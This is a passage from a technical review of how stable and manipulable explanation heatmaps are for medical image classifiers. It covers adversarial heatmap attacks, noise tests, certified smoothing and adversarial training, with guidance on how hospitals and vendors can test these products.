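Although the averages reverse, the more stable model changes between the two methods for only one of the five classes, pneumonia. With both methods, DenseNet201 was more stable on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 was more stable on tuberculosis and lung opacity. The average also depends on how the classes are weighted. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis makes up more than half of the average, though it accounts for only 4.2% of the test images. Without these weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, an effect the authors class as negligible.

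The finding that InceptionV3's results depend on the heatmap method is well supported. Its IoU for COVID-19 was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201 scored about 0.82 with both. Testing InceptionV3 only with LayerCAM would not have revealed this dependence. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that InceptionV3's parallel pathways are responsible.

Testing only the explanation method best suited to a model and task would require a sound way to match methods to models, and Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody has one. They attribute the popularity of Grad-CAM in medicine to habit. They cite a theoretical result by Han and colleagues that no single method can approximate a model faithfully in every setting. They also cite a survey by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and point to InceptionV3, which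 was stable under one method but not under another. They note that the FDA researchers' framework, too, measures consistency within one method at a time.

This answer refutes a general claim such as "our model gives stable explanations", but it is weaker against a claim about a single method. If a hospital shows its radiologists only LayerCAM maps, only the stability of those maps matters to them, and Elangovan and Ting accept a claim that names its method. They did not test fidelity, so their figures can't show whether LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++ is closer to what the network computes. Even if the two methods had agreed, both could be wrong in the same way, because they start from the same activations and gradients. The better reason to require a second method is that it makes selective reporting harder. A vendor that can choose its method after seeing the results can report 0.777 and omit 0.643.

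Others hold that different methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal and even informative. Elangovan and Ting largely agree, and conclude that one method can't represent them all. They are wary of averaging the methods' results into a single score, because a hospital would still not know which result to act on when one method suggests stability and the other does not.

The study is most useful to a hospital as a model for checking an updated system. Accuracy figures would not have revealed how far the heatmaps had moved. The hospital can keep a reference set, which is a fixed collection of cases with their approved explanations, and run it through both the old and the new version before the new one goes live. It should compare the results disease by disease, because an average can hide a collapse like the one for COVID-19. Explanations can also change gradually while a system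 is in use, which is known as explanation drift and calls for continuous monitoring as well. A person should review a heatmap that has moved, but the change may be an improvement, for instance if the old version marked a chest drain and the new one marks the collapsed lung. The vendor should also keep the explanation method and its settings fixed when it replaces the model, because otherwise the hospital can't tell which change moved the heatmap.

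## Adversarial tests of heatmaps on three kinds of medical image

A lower radiation dose, a tilted breast or a retrained model can unintentionally change a heatmap. In an adversarial test, the defender deliberately searches for the perturbation that changes the heatmap most while preserving the prediction. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, ran such a test on skin, retinal and chest images, with eight networks and ten explanation methods. They also tested the same networks on images with ordinary noise, which allows the effects of deliberate and accidental changes to be compared.

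### The search as an optimisation problem

Write $g(f,x)$ for the heatmap, as before, and $c(x)$ for the diagnosis the model predicts. The software first computes the heatmap of the original image and lists the $k$ pixels with the highest importance. Call this list $P$. It then looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \phi(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in P} g(f,x')_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x')=c(x),\quad \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\frac{2}{255},\quad 0\le x'_i\le 1.$$

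$\phi$ is the average importance of the listed pixels in the new heatmap. For example, if the scores of three listed pixels fall from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, $\phi$ drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The conditions keep the diagnosis the same, limit how much each pixel's value can change, and keep every value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An ordinary screen shows 256 grey levels, so a limit of 2/255 lets each pixel become at most two levels lighter or darker.

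A diagnosis jumps from one class to another, with no gradual change to guide a step-by-step search. Repetto and colleagues therefore replaced the condition that the diagnosis stay the same with a penalty, and minimised $\phi(x') + \lambda L(x')$. Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original diagnosis. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The weight $\lambda$, set to 0.0001, controls how much the diagnosis counts in the search relative to the heatmap.

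The search starts from a copy of the image and runs for 100 rounds. As in Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, each round moves every pixel a small step, here in the direction that lowers the total. The software then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than 2/255 from its original value. If the diagnosis is still the original one and $\phi$ is the lowest so far, it saves the image. The steps get smaller towards the end, and the last saved image is the result.

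The formula has two loopholes. It requires only that the predicted class stay the same, so the model's confidence may fall from 95% to 55%, and a faithful heatmap might reasonably change with it. As written, $\phi$ also falls if the whole heatmap fades evenly, but a clinician would not see that fading on a display that stretches the colours.

### The agreement score

The researchers compared the heatmaps before and after with SSIM, with the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels) and with a new measure they call convolution density agreement. To compute it, the software replaces each pixel of a heatmap with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, then divides by the total so that all the values add up to 1. This turns the two heatmaps into distributions $D_a$ and $D_b$, which record what share of the heat lies where. With $M$ as the average of the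 two distributions, the score is

$$\rho = 1-\mathrm{JSD}(D_a\|D_b),\qquad \mathrm{JSD}(D_a\|D_b)=\frac12\sum_i D_{a,i}\log_2\frac{D_{a,i}}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i D_{b,i}\log_2\frac{D_{b,i}}{M_i}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the earlier example, two heatmaps each mark 400 pixels and share 300, which gives an IoU of 0.6. If the heat is spread evenly over the marked pixels, their agreement before smoothing is 0.75.

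The smoothing step is meant to allow for small shifts, but it works only for very small ones. If all the heat is in one pixel and moves one pixel sideways, the agreement is 0.67. It falls to 0.33 after two pixels and to 0 after three, the same as if the heat had moved to the far side of the image.

### Results of the attack

The team used three sets of images from MedMNIST, a public collection of standardised medical images: 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, 109,309 retinal scans in four classes, and 5,856 children's chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. All were 224 by 224 pixels. Four of the networks were convolutional (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four were vision transformers. Each network classified 91% to 95% of the test images correctly. For each explanation method, the team attacked 100 randomly chosen test images.

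Each range below gives the lowest and highest averages across four networks and three kinds of image. An unchanged heatmap would score 1.

| Explanation method | What it computes | SSIM after attack | Agreement after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | 0.27–0.45 | 0.44–0.76 |
| Input × Gradient | Gradient times pixel value | 0.23–0.66 | 0.55–0.67 |
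| Integrated Gradients | Gradients summed between a blank image and the real one | 0.28–0.76 | 0.60–0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | Effect of each pixel relative to a baseline image | 0.38–0.86 | 0.56–0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of activation grids | 0.33–0.65 | 0.35–0.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | The same, with weights from higher derivatives | 0.23–0.54 | 0.54–0.77 |
| FinerCAM | Grad-CAM with features of similar classes suppressed | 0.26–0.79 | 0.34–0.60 |
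| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies | 0.62–0.93 | 0.60–0.78 |
| AttnLRP (transformers) | Relevance traced back layer by layer | 0.53–1.00 | 0.64–0.96 |
| LibraGrad (transformers) | Grad-CAM++ with adjusted gradients | 0.27–0.59 | 0.29–0.84 |

On SSIM, SmoothGrad was clearly the most stable method for convolutional networks, and the plain gradient was among the least stable. The Grad-CAM family also scored poorly. With Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt, the skin images averaged an SSIM of only 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so the damage must have varied greatly from one image to the next. A hospital would learn more from the share of images whose heatmap moved off the lesion than from this average, but the article does not report that share.

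The choice of method mattered even more for transformers. AttnLRP maps of retinal scans barely changed (SSIM 0.96 to 1.00), but SSIM fell as low as 0.53 for its maps of chest X-rays. LibraGrad's SSIM never exceeded 0.59 on any kind of image. MedViT, the one transformer designed for medical images, had the lowest agreement of the four in every comparison.

### Compression, grain and low contrast

Repetto and colleagues then applied three simulated faults to every test image, without using the search: reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle (grainy noise from the sensor or its electronics). The results for ResNet50 on skin images show the pattern well. Each cell gives SSIM first, then agreement.

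| Disturbance | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | 91% | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.78 |
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.36 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.77 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.75 |

Reduced contrast is the most informative of the three faults because it lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The plain gradient maps still changed drastically, while the Grad-CAM++ maps barely changed. But on ConvNeXt, the same reduction in contrast lowered the SSIM of the Grad-CAM++ maps to 0.58, while accuracy stayed at 93%. Grad-CAM++ is therefore not stable in general, even under a fault that every clinic will encounter.

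The rows for compression and speckle are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 14 and 18 points, so many of the altered images must have received a different diagnosis, and the article doesn't mention discarding those pairs.

On the transformers, the better method depended on the measure. With compressed skin images, LibraGrad had the better agreement (0.70 to 0.79, against 0.53 to 0.65 for AttnLRP), but AttnLRP had the better SSIM on all four networks.

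### Why the measures disagree

The metrics disagree partly because heatmaps contain different amounts of heat. Grad-CAM++ highlights broad patches and SmoothGrad produces finer detail, so the same relative change involves far more heat in a Grad-CAM++ map. Under JPEG compression on ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ had an ℓ2 distance of 25.9, compared with 9.6 for SmoothGrad, although its SSIM and agreement were both better. The ℓ2 distance is useful for comparing two attacks on one method, but it is a poor guide to which of two very different methods is more stable.

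SSIM and agreement also differ because SSIM compares the pattern within each small window, whereas agreement measures only whether roughly the same share of heat lies in roughly the same place. SSIM therefore drops sharply when specks are rearranged. Repetto and colleagues take the fairly high agreement of plain gradient maps as a sign that the maps' overall structure often survives the attack.

The agreement may instead be an effect of smoothing, which makes even unrelated maps more alike. Two unrelated maps that each mark a random half of the pixels share half of their heat by chance, which gives an agreement of 0.5 before smoothing. Averaging over nine pixels evens out both maps and raises the agreement above 0.9. Real gradient maps are less even, so their chance level will be lower, but an agreement of 0.75 means little until somebody has measured that level. Comparing the heatmaps of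 different patients would provide this measurement.

### Why a small change can move a heatmap so far

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to curvature. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel. The images that the model gives the same score, say 0.9, form a surface in this space, and an attacker who wants to keep the score has to stay on it. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the surface, so the more sharply the surface bends, the faster the gradient map changes as the attacker moves along it.

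A circle shows the effect. On a circle of radius 1, walking a distance of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.05, the same walk turns it by about 115 degrees. For a smooth network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version. If $n(p)$ is the gradient map at image $p$, scaled to length 1, then for nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0),$$

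where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. On a curved surface this path can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so images that look alike may be far apart in the sense that matters. The formula gives a ceiling, and strong curvature doesn't guarantee that an attacker will reach it. The proof also covers only gradient maps.

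The problem grows with the number of pixels. Changing one pixel by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.008. Changing all 50,176 pixels of a greyscale image by that amount moves it 224 times as far, about 1.76, and the change is still invisible to the eye.

Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that an attacker can choose the new heatmap. They altered a photograph of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a cat, without changing the predicted class. They did the same with 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods.

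### Earlier attacks on chest X-rays

Zhang, Chao and colleagues soon applied the attack to radiology. In *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* (2021), they reported that they could push heatmaps towards a chosen pattern on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, without changing the predictions. Repetto and colleagues describe the closest earlier work by "Zhang et al." as the reverse attack, which changes the diagnosis and keeps the heatmap. They mean a different group, Xinyang Zhang and colleagues, who published *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* in 2020.

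The CheXpert team did both in its later journal article, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. The team trained two networks to detect five findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and tested seven explanation methods on 202 X-rays. In one experiment, it altered the images to reverse the prediction while keeping the heatmap the same. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, but the heatmaps stayed similar to the originals (SSIM between 0.76 and 0.88), so a clinician would have seen a wrong result with a familiar-looking explanation.

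In the other experiment, the team kept the prediction the same but shifted the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner of the image. The AUC stayed at 0.88. SSIM with the original heatmap was between 0.32 and 0.54, and SSIM with the target square was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 to 0.94 for the other methods. This shows that the attacker controlled which area the heatmap highlighted, although a heatmap that highlights an empty corner would fool nobody.

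Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its weights. They used three networks of their own to alter the X-rays, then fed the images to the prototype. Its average AUC fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps barely changed (SSIM above 0.88). They tried only this first kind of attack on the prototype, not the kind that moves heatmaps while preserving predictions.

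Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and tried to pick out the altered one. One was right in 23.3% of pairs and the other in 44.8%. The researchers conclude that the changes are difficult to spot. The second figure fits that conclusion, since guessing would give about 50%, but the first is too low to be explained by guessing. Unless the radiologists could decline to answer, the first one probably noticed differences but often mistook the original for the altered image.

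### How hard the search pushed

An adversarial test with a weak search can miss failures, and there is reason to think Repetto and colleagues' search was weak in places. Three of their four convolutional networks use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, the surfaces of equal score consist of flat facets that meet at creases. The gradient is constant on each facet and jumps at the creases.

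This is awkward for an attack on a plain gradient map. To lower $\phi$, the search needs to know how the heatmap changes when pixel $j$ changes. For a map that shows the gradient of the raw score, this is

$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x'_j}=\frac1k\sum_{i\in P}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x'_i\,\partial x'_j},$$

and with ReLU these second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The only guidance left comes from the penalty that protects the diagnosis. Dombrowski and colleagues got round this by replacing ReLU during the search with softplus, a smooth curve that follows ReLU closely but has a usable second derivative:

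$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

Dombrowski and colleagues then tested the finished image on the original network, a step that Repetto and colleagues do not mention. Repetto and colleagues ran 100 rounds, while Dombrowski and colleagues ran 1,500 for gradient maps on their main network.

The published results suggest that this mattered. ConvNeXt uses a smooth function in place of ReLU, so the search should work properly on it. On skin images, the attack cut the agreement of its plain gradient maps to 0.49, well below the 0.64 to 0.69 that speckle and compression left. On the three ReLU networks, the attack did about as much damage as the noise, leaving agreement at 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.62 to 0.76 for speckle and compression. Chest X-rays show the same pattern. On retinal scans, however, the attack did more damage than speckle or compression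 on all four networks, so vanishing derivatives cannot fully explain the results. The comparison is also rough because the noise had no 2/255 limit and sometimes changed the diagnosis.

On ResNet50 with skin images, SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.61 or 0.62 under all four disturbances, and its ℓ2 distance was almost constant too. A targeted attack, a loss of contrast, compression and speckle are very unlikely to do equal damage. SmoothGrad averages gradients over randomly noisy copies of an image, so two runs on the same untouched image give slightly different maps. This variation may explain most of the drop in SSIM to about 0.62. A second run on each original image would have shown whether it does, but the article reports none.

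Other teams have manipulated SmoothGrad maps. In Zhang and colleagues' corner experiment, SSIM with the original fell to 0.51 and SSIM with the target square reached 0.82 to 0.88. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked smoothed maps directly and found them much harder to change than plain gradient maps, though not immune. SmoothGrad therefore seems harder to attack than the plain gradient, but Repetto and colleagues' figures don't show how much a determined attacker could change it.

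A sample of 100 images is enough to estimate the average well, since a standard deviation of 0.14 makes the average uncertain by about 0.014. But it may include very few images of the rarer of the seven skin diagnoses, and it is too small to find the worst cases. The images' small size is a bigger limitation, because a hospital's X-ray has perhaps a hundred times as many pixels and goes through a resizing step that could weaken the attack.

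### Attackers without the model's weights

The search needs gradients, which require full access to the model. A vendor or anyone who obtains the weights has this access, but an outsider with a stolen archive password usually does not.

In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. Many clinical systems display both, as a score and a heatmap. In a single step, the attack changed heatmaps much more than random noise of comparable strength did, with little effect on the predicted probabilities. It worked on all three explanation methods they tried and was stronger against a vision transformer than against a convolutional network. They tested it on everyday photographs, so its strength on medical images is unknown.

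Models that relate images to text are vulnerable too. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) redirected the heatmaps of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, on three collections of everyday photographs. The overlap between the hottest regions before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 (a modest shift), while the average change in probability never exceeded 0.004. They call the attack grey-box, but it uses the model's gradients. The paper's chest X-ray example is hypothetical.

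### Running the test on a clinical product

The manufacturer is better placed than the hospital to run this test because it has the model's weights. A hospital can ask for the results before buying and try *EXIAA*-style attacks itself if the product lets it submit its own images and export the heatmaps.

The tester should alter the image at a point that a real attacker could reach, such as the file in the archive, save and reload it, and then run the whole explanation pipeline. Reloading matters because files store whole grey levels, and rounding can erase a change that worked in memory. The tester should also convert the pixel limit to the image's own grey levels. On an X-ray with 4,096 levels, a limit of 2/255 of the full range lets each pixel change by about 32 levels, and someone should check that radiologists can't see the difference in the brightness window they normally use.

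The search should suit the explanation method. For ReLU networks, the tester should replace ReLU with a smooth function during the search. For SmoothGrad, each round should average over many noisy copies of the image to reduce the effect of random variation. Dividing $\phi$ by the total heat closes the fading loophole, and limiting the change in the model's score closes the other one. The tester should start the search from several slightly different images and add rounds until the result stops getting worse.

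To interpret the scores, testers can compare them with scores from two runs on the same unaltered image, from random noise within the same pixel limit, and from heatmaps of different patients. If the attack does no more damage than random noise, the product hasn't passed, because either the search for an attack failed or the heatmap is so unstable that random noise alone can change it.

A useful report might read like this invented example: "We attacked 400 X-rays with confirmed pneumonia, with full access to the model. With pixel changes limited to 2/255, the heatmap's hottest point moved out of the outlined area in 31% of the images where it had started inside. Random noise moved it out in 2%, and a repeat run in none. The model's score never changed by more than 0.02." The report should also break the figures down by diagnosis, repeat them for smaller and larger pixel limits, and show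 the worst heatmaps.

The report should also give the settings, including $k$, the number of rounds and the step size. Repetto and colleagues published their code, but their article does not give the value of $k$. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, warns that fidelity tests that alter pixels are sensitive to such design choices, and the same is likely true here.

The 31% in the example is a minimum, because a better search could find harmful changes for more of the images. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the test when researchers publish a stronger attack, as well as after every change to the model or the explanation method.

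## Making heatmaps harder to manipulate

A manufacturer whose heatmap fails an adversarial test can change how it computes the map or trains the model. Most of these changes make an attack harder without ruling it out. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for each pixel, but only against very small changes to the image.

### Averaging over noise and over methods

In symbols, SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of an image is

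$$\hat g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $n$ is the number of copies. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used 100 copies. Suppose a pixel in a lesion has gradients of 3, 2, 4 and 3 in four noisy copies, while a background pixel has 4, −3, −4 and 3. In the first copy the background pixel looks more important, but over all four copies the lesion pixel averages 3 and the background pixel averages 0.

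Averaging also makes an attack harder. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. Attackers who know about the averaging can still change the heatmap, as the earlier experiments on SmoothGrad showed.

In 2020, Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the heatmaps from several explanation methods. If the software averages three maps with equal amounts of heat and an attacker moves one of them completely off the lesion, two-thirds of the heat stays where it was. The attacker also has to guess which methods the defender uses. The defence is weaker against an adaptive attack, which can target the average directly. Methods that share the same gradients may also fail together, and averaging a good map with two bad ones gives a worse map than the good one alone.

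### A vote for each pixel

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a vote. Their procedure works with any explanation method because it uses only the finished heatmaps.

1. Choose a percentage $K$. Mark the $K$% of pixels with the highest importance and leave the rest unmarked.
2. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.15$. Compute and mark a new heatmap for each copy.
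3. For each pixel, count the copies in which it is marked.
4. Certify the pixel as marked if the count is high enough to show that noise would leave it marked more than 75% of the time. Certify it as unmarked by the same rule. Colour every other pixel grey, which means no guarantee.

With $\tau$ for the 75% threshold, the guarantee holds for any change to the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

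where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The length of a change is the ℓ2 distance between the original and the altered image.

The software can certify a pixel that is marked in 97 of the 100 copies, even after testing all 50,176 pixels of the image, because a count that high would occur about twice in a billion trials if the pixel's true share were only 75%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is 0.674, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.101. A pixel marked in 80 copies stays grey, because a true share of 75% gives a count of 80 or more about 15% of the time.

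The formula comes from the worst case. Suppose a pixel is marked in a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and an attacker moves the image by a distance $\|\delta\|$. The most damage occurs when a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path separates the copies that mark the pixel from those that don't. The share then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

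If the share starts at 75%, a move of 0.05 lowers it to 63%, and a move of 0.101 lowers it to 50%. A larger move could flip the vote.

The formula supports a slightly weaker claim than Anani and colleagues' statement that the certified map stays the same within the radius. At 63%, the pixel still has a majority but no longer clears the threshold, so a new run on the altered image could turn it grey. Within the radius, then, an attacker may be able to turn a marked pixel grey, which a radiologist would see, but can't turn it into an unmarked one.

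A hospital would use the guarantee in reverse. If someone altered the scan by less than the radius before it arrived, every pixel certified on the altered scan would have the same majority on the original.

Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole image, such as a minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. Even with 90% overlap, the missing 10% could include an entire small lesion. Certifying each pixel separately avoids this problem.

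### How much the radius covers

The default radius is much smaller than the changes made by the attacks in the previous section. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.10 allows about 650 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale image to change by one level out of 256. Repetto and colleagues' adversarial test let every pixel change by two levels, a distance of about 1.76 on such an image. On an X-ray with 4,096 levels, shrunk to the same size, the certificate would cover a change of only one level in every pixel.

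More noise gives a larger radius. But certifying a radius of 1.76 at the same threshold would take noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, which is more than twice the full range from black to white and would leave nothing in the image that a model could recognise.

Raising the threshold also enlarges the radius, but it requires more copies. When the researchers raised it to 95%, no method certified any pixels. This was unavoidable with 100 copies, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% gets all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, which is above the 0.1% error rate the researchers allowed.

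### Which heatmaps could be certified

The researchers tested 12 explanation methods on five networks, using 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday images. They computed each map both at the pixel level and at the network's last spatial layer, where the map is coarser.

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) and RISE did best overall. LRP passes the model's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and assigns more importance to the pixels that were visible when the score was high. At the pixel level, almost none of the pixels in the other gradient-based maps could be certified. All methods were more stable at the last layer, so coarser maps are easier to certify.

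To check whether certified marks were in the right place, the researchers put four photographs of different things in a two-by-two grid and asked for an explanation of one. Random marks would land in the correct photograph 25% of the time. When only the top 10% of pixels counted, LRP, RISE and a related masking method put nearly all their certified marks in the correct photograph.

At the last layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but they located the correct photograph no better than chance and produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. Deleting the pixels they marked still lowered the model's confidence sharply, probably because the deletion itself disrupted the image. A vendor could make these useless maps look excellent by reporting only the share of certified pixels and a deletion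 score.

### The computing cost

A certified map requires 100 heatmaps instead of one. For Grad-CAM, this means 100 forward and backward passes through the network, about the same as SmoothGrad with 100 copies. A hospital's graphics processor could probably do this in seconds. RISE requires far more computation. The researchers used 6,000 masks for each heatmap, so one certified map takes 600,000 runs of the model. At 2 milliseconds per run, that is 20 minutes per image. The researchers say they tested only 100 photographs because sampling takes so much computation.

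RISE may be fast enough for an audit of a few hundred cases, but it would be too slow for a triage tool that has to flag a collapsed lung immediately.

### What a certificate leaves open

Many harmless changes are far larger than the radius. If a scan shifts sideways by one pixel, a 100-pixel edge between two areas that differ in brightness by 0.5 contributes a distance of 5 on its own. Rotations and contrast changes cause the same problem, so the consistency checks described earlier are still necessary.

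The certificate also doesn't check the model itself. If a supplier has trained a model to produce misleading heatmaps that remain stable under noise, the software will certify them. It will also certify a stable map that has little to do with the model's reasoning, as the grid patterns show. Since the software certifies the map before it is rendered and stored, an insider can still replace the finished overlay.

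The diagnosis needs a separate certificate. Randomised smoothing can provide one, but only if the system reaches the diagnosis by a vote over noisy copies of the input.

### Training the model instead

Training a model to resist heatmap manipulation leaves most of the extra work to the developer, and the hospital then computes heatmaps as quickly as before. Tang and colleagues designed ATEX for this kind of training. For each training image, the software takes a step in the direction of the gradient map, then a random step at right angles to it. It trains the model to give the same output before and after the second step. If these random steps never change the output, the gradient has to keep pointing the same way.

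On small pictures of clothing, at the largest attack size tested, the rank correlation between heatmaps before and after a targeted attack was 0.700 with ATEX and 0.540 with a model that only replaced ReLU with a smooth function. Penalising changes in the heatmap directly did almost as well, at 0.693, but took five times as long per batch, so ATEX's main advantage over that approach is speed.

ATEX did much worse in a later test on Grad-CAM. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared it with ordinary adversarial training, which was invented to protect predictions and ignores heatmaps. For a model with parameters $\theta$, a loss $\mathcal L$ and correct labels $y$, ordinary adversarial training solves

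$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

The software repeatedly finds the small change $\delta$ that most worsens the prediction without altering any pixel by more than $\epsilon$, and trains the model to classify the altered image correctly.

In tests reported in Noppel's dissertation, an attacker tried to turn the heatmaps of small colour photographs into a square without changing the prediction, and could alter each pixel by up to 8/255. Three versions of ordinary adversarial training reduced the attacker's success rate to zero, but ATEX failed to stop the attack. Most versions that trained specifically against forged heatmaps also failed, although they needed about six times as much computing.

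The comparison may be unfair to the specialised methods. The ordinary versions of adversarial training ran for ten passes through the data, while the methods aimed at forged heatmaps ran for only a few. The settings for ATEX also came from a different network. The results are therefore stronger evidence that ordinary adversarial training works than that the specialised methods are worse.

Noppel checked whether the defended models had learned to show one constant heatmap by comparing each model's heatmaps on unaltered images before and after the defensive training. Ordinary adversarial training changed these heatmaps only modestly.

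### Steadier maps with a worse stability score

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found a possible drawback of adversarial training. They studied plain gradient maps and Integrated Gradients on three collections of everyday images. Adversarial training made the maps before and after adding random noise more similar (by SSIM) when the noise didn't change the prediction. But it worsened relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the heatmap by the change in the model's output.

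They then added a smoothing block near the start of the network. It blurs each grid of activations over a 3-by-3 window, mixes the blurred grids and adds the result to the original activations, so later layers still have the fine detail. The ROS figures in the table are for plain gradient maps, and lower is better.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
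|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered about two-thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. It further improved similarity under random noise.

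Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate while the prediction stays the same. The higher ROS does not establish this, because ROS divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the model's output, and adversarial training also makes the output less sensitive. Suppose a small change to the input used to move the heatmap by 30% and the output by 0.1, a ratio of 3. If the same change now moves the heatmap by 20% and the output by 0.05, the ratio rises to 4 even though the heatmap is steadier. Adversarial training also leaves more heatmap pixels with values near zero, which can raise ROS further because a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%.

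The differences on ImageNette may also be due to chance. At the settings the researchers describe, their Gaussian filter weights all nine cells of the window nearly equally, which makes it almost identical to a mean filter. Yet the mean filter gave a ROS of 2.52 and the Gaussian filter 2.77. That gap is larger than the rise from 2.74 to 2.88 that adversarial training seemed to cause.

Noppel's results avoid the problem with ROS because he measured how far the heatmap moved without dividing by the change in output. But they concern Grad-CAM, so a developer who uses plain gradient maps would still need to test those adversarially.

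The loss of accuracy is a more serious obstacle in medicine. Few hospitals would accept a model that makes 10 to 30 more errors per 100 images in exchange for a steadier heatmap. People looking at the maps may not notice the loss. When 65 graduate students rated maps from the first two collections, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 out of 5 for the model with ordinary training and 3.14 for the one with adversarial training and smoothing, although the second model was about 10 percentage points less accurate.

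### Small lesions

Radiologists may object that smoothing hides small lesions. For certified maps, part of the problem is that they mark a fixed share of the image's pixels. On a chest X-ray 350 mm wide, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, a 10 mm nodule covers about 32 pixels. Even the smallest share that Anani and colleagues tried, 5%, marks about 2,500 pixels, so most would lie outside the nodule.

The noise could do more harm by hiding faint nodules. Its standard deviation of 0.15 equals 38 grey levels out of 256, and a faint nodule may differ from the surrounding lung by less than that. If the model fails to detect the nodule in nearly all the noisy copies, the software could certify the nodule's pixels as unmarked. The guarantee would be mathematically correct, but a radiologist might take it as proof that the model had ignored the nodule in the clean image.

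However, fine detail can survive, at least where the contrast is high. In one photograph of a fish, LRP's certified marks at 5% picked out the eye. Grad-CAM has less detail to lose, since each of the 49 cells in its usual grid would cover about 50 mm of that X-ray. The objection is therefore strongest for detailed maps of faint findings, which none of these experiments included.

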